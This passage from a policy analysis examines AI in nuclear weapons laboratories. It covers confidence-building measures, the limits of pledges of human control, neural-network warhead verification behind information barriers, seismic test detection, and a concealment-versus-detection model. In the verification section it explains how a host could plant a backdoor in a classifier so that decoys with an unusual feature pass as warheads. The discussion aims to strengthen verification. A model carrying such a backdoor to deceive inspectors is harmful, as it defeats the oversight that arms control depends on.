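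Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate could develop a common way to assess AI risks across their nuclear enterprises, under the heading of stockpile safety and security. They compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The comparison is encouraging because a state can benefit when a rival's weapons become safer, though it is less clear that it benefits when they become more reliable. Sharing methods for catching a surrogate model's errors would help a rival with both safety and reliability.

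Published rules for human review would probably expose the fewest secrets. A laboratory could announce that specialists must repeat any surrogate result with the full simulation before using it in certification. Outsiders would then know the standard but not whether staff followed it. To provide some evidence, a government could plant known errors and publish the share that reviewers caught. A result such as 45 of 50 would reveal little about any warhead. The independent audits that Kimball wants for nuclear operations could also cover these figures. In the United States, GAO and Congress could conduct these audits with classified access. A foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe them, and American officials would have even less reason to believe a Chinese auditor who answered to the same leadership as the laboratory.

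Monitoring computers seems closest to traditional arms control, because chips and electricity are physical. Inspectors could count processors, measure power use or install devices that record what kind of program is running. But most of the computing behind a surrogate goes into the ordinary simulations that supply its training data, and a weapons laboratory would run many of those anyway. Inspectors who detected the simulations could not tell whether someone later trained a network on the results.

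Monitoring the training of large models would not help much either, since Los Alamos received its OpenAI model already trained. Inspectors would learn more from detailed logs, but they would also learn about the weapons, because a sudden burst of runs might show that specialists were worried about a particular warhead. A state would therefore probably refuse to share such logs. Even if it agreed, it could still move the sensitive work to an undeclared computer.

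Of the five measures, notice of new warhead types has the best chance of changing a careful rival's mind, because satellites and spies might confirm its consequences. Published rules and harmless test results are easier to agree on and could begin without a treaty. None of the five would prove that a laboratory had stopped using AI.

### Why pledges of human control do not cover the laboratories

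Seven nuclear-armed states have made statements about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but these do not necessarily govern warhead work. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording up to July 2026 and does not include Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Joint paper, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
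| United States | National report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
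| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Support for the 2024 summit text described below | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |

Most of these texts are explicitly about the use of nuclear weapons. A laboratory could let an AI agent design a whole warhead without breaking the American, British or French pledge, because designing a weapon is not deciding to fire it.

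The word "informing" could arguably extend the pledge to reliability estimates. Military planners need to know how reliable a warhead is before they decide how many to assign to a target, so a reliability estimate eventually informs a decision on use. But even on this reading, the pledge would only require a person to be involved in the estimate, and the American laboratory directors already sign the yearly assessment. The Russian and Indian statements are broader. Read literally, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would include a decision to certify one. Neither government has indicated that it means this, and neither statement specifies what a person would have to do.

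Support is also weaker than the list suggests. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024, 60 of about 100 countries adopted a non-binding text that included the pledge, but China did not, according to GZERO Media (2024). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only about a third of the countries at a later summit agreed to a declaration on AI in warfare, and that the United States and China both stayed out. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was dropped from an American-led declaration in 2023. Su and colleagues explain that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected to it, partly because they feared it would make a human decision to use the weapons look legitimate.

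The newest commitment is the broadest and vaguest. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Warhead design is not a military operation, so the understanding would not cover it. In September the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That channel might be a more natural place to discuss laboratories, if either government wanted to.

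### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside

Machine learning could also help inspectors. Future treaties may limit all warheads, including those in storage, or require states to dismantle some of them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a sealed container was a warhead and not a decoy. Measuring the object's radiation can show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

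An information barrier can avoid this problem. The host brings the container to a detector in a sealed housing. A computer inside the housing compares the radiation with an agreed standard, shows the inspectors only a green or red light, and erases the measurement. The standard can be a short list of properties that any warhead should have, or a stored measurement from an object that both sides accept as genuine. The SS-20 detector used a simpler version of this idea by measuring only what inspectors needed to tell two missiles apart.

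The host worries that the equipment will leak the measurement, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to pass any object. One remedy is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. They can also test the chosen unit on harmless objects before and after the real measurement.

A neural network might tell warheads from decoys better than a fixed rule, especially when containers and background radiation vary. But it also makes it harder to protect the host's secrets and to rule out cheating by the host. If the host trained the network on real warheads, the network's parameters might contain traces of secret measurements, so the host could not let inspectors examine them. The host could also have planted a backdoor that made the network identify any decoy with some unusual feature as a warhead. A digital fingerprint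 of the file would prove that the network in use was the one the inspectors had tested, but not that it had no backdoor.

Simulated training data, like those used for the Chinese inspection network, would avoid the leak because both sides could see them. But someone would still have to show that a network trained this way works on real warheads, which only the host can supply. Good results on simulated decoys are also weak evidence that the network would detect a decoy that a state designed to fool it.

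Even a fairly accurate system could cause diplomatic trouble. In a hypothetical case, a host presents 100 warheads for dismantling, and the system shows the wrong light for 5 percent of objects, whether warheads or decoys. An honest host would get about five red lights and a host that had swapped in one decoy about six, so nobody could tell them apart. If the errors were random, measuring every object twice and counting only double reds as failures would cut the expected number of false accusations to 0.25 and still catch a decoy 90 percent of the time. It would not help if the errors came from a type of container missing from the network's training data.

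Several countries work on methods for verifying warheads through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The European Union supports the partnership and a proposed UN group of technical experts. This work would matter most for a treaty that counted warheads. An inspection confirming that a container holds a warhead cannot show whether AI helped to design that warhead.

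### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Inspectors could more easily trust learned models that detect explosive tests, because the evidence is not secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organisation preparing to enforce the test-ban treaty uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The organisation combines records of ground shaking, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive material. Its goal is for the whole monitoring system to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the learned models.

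Combining different kinds of evidence helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. If ground shaking and radioactive traces each gave a false alarm in one case out of 100, and the errors were independent, both would do so in one case out of 10,000. But a well-sealed underground test may release no detectable radioactive material. Analysts would then have to rely on the shaking alone, as they largely do with the American accusation about China's test site in 2020.

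The training data are also least helpful for the cases now in dispute. Most records of nuclear explosions come from tests decades ago, many of them large, while the current accusations concern very small tests that the tester may have muffled. A network that performs well on the old records may be extrapolating when it classifies a new event. Chemical explosions of known size and location, like the one NNSA set off in Nevada in September 2026, can provide better examples. If researchers keep some of these out of the training data, they can also use them to test the network fairly.

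A government accused of nuclear testing could dismiss the findings of a neural network that it had not trained. It can train its own on seismic records, since the test-ban organisation shares its data with the treaty's members. If networks from several countries agreed on an event, the accusation would be harder to dismiss. But networks trained on the same past records may make the same errors, so analysts would still need to explain the conclusion from the physics of the signal.

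### A model of hiding and finding

Whether improvements in detection can keep up with improvements in concealment is a question that Allison and Herzog tried to answer with mathematics. Their subject is a state that secretly tries to build its first nuclear weapon, not warhead work in a state that already has them. They give concealment a score P and detection a score D, and define the balance at any time as

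P − D.

The concealment score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50, reflecting the common view that inspectors have the advantage today. AI and other technologies then raise the concealment score along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and slower as it approaches a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after crises. In the standard case, it gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a "moonshot" programme, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and the detectors also become more sensitive to a change in the balance.

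The balance determines the chance of catching an attempt. That chance is roughly even when the scores are equal, and never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume that states make one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In some versions, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead, because more states are tempted. The model gives these expected numbers of undetected attempts over ten years:

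| Initial doubling time of concealment | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, with temptation | Moonshot, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The bottom row is easy to check by hand. With standard detection, concealment overtakes detection after about 1.1 years. For the remaining 8.9 years, 90 percent of attempts stay hidden, so at 0.05 attempts a year the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.05 × 0.9 × 8.9, or about 0.40. When temptation raises that number to 1.44, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 76 percent.

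Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless AI improves very quickly, in which case governments would also have to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb. The first part is plausible, but the exception for rapid AI progress depends heavily on the ceiling they chose for concealment. Even the moonshot raises detection only to 82, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment must overtake detection if it rises fast enough. With a ceiling of 80, detection would regain the lead in year six. They describe the ceiling as a stylised stand-in for physical limits such as the supply of materials, and nobody knows where those limits lie on this scale.

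The paper also appears to overstate the model's sensitivity to the minimum chance of detection. It says that raising this minimum from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By the paper's own formula, the share of attempts that stay hidden would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, which cuts the risk by about 6 percent.

They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and acknowledge that it leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. They also discuss the objection of another scholar, Montgomery, that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who can use it. That is a reasonable point about software, but even with AI, a secret programme still needs uranium or plutonium.

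The need for material is also why the model transfers poorly to warhead work. Inspectors look for secret programmes mainly by watching for the production of nuclear material, since later work on a weapon can take place in small buildings. A nuclear-armed state already has the material, and the locations of its laboratories are known. A rival trying to find out how those laboratories use AI would have no obvious starting value for D.

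The model's lesson about timing may carry over. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size. They recommend that agreements include standing technical bodies that can revise monitoring methods as technology changes. New START had a joint commission, as earlier US nuclear treaties did, and a successor could let its commission take up AI in warhead work without waiting for a separate treaty.
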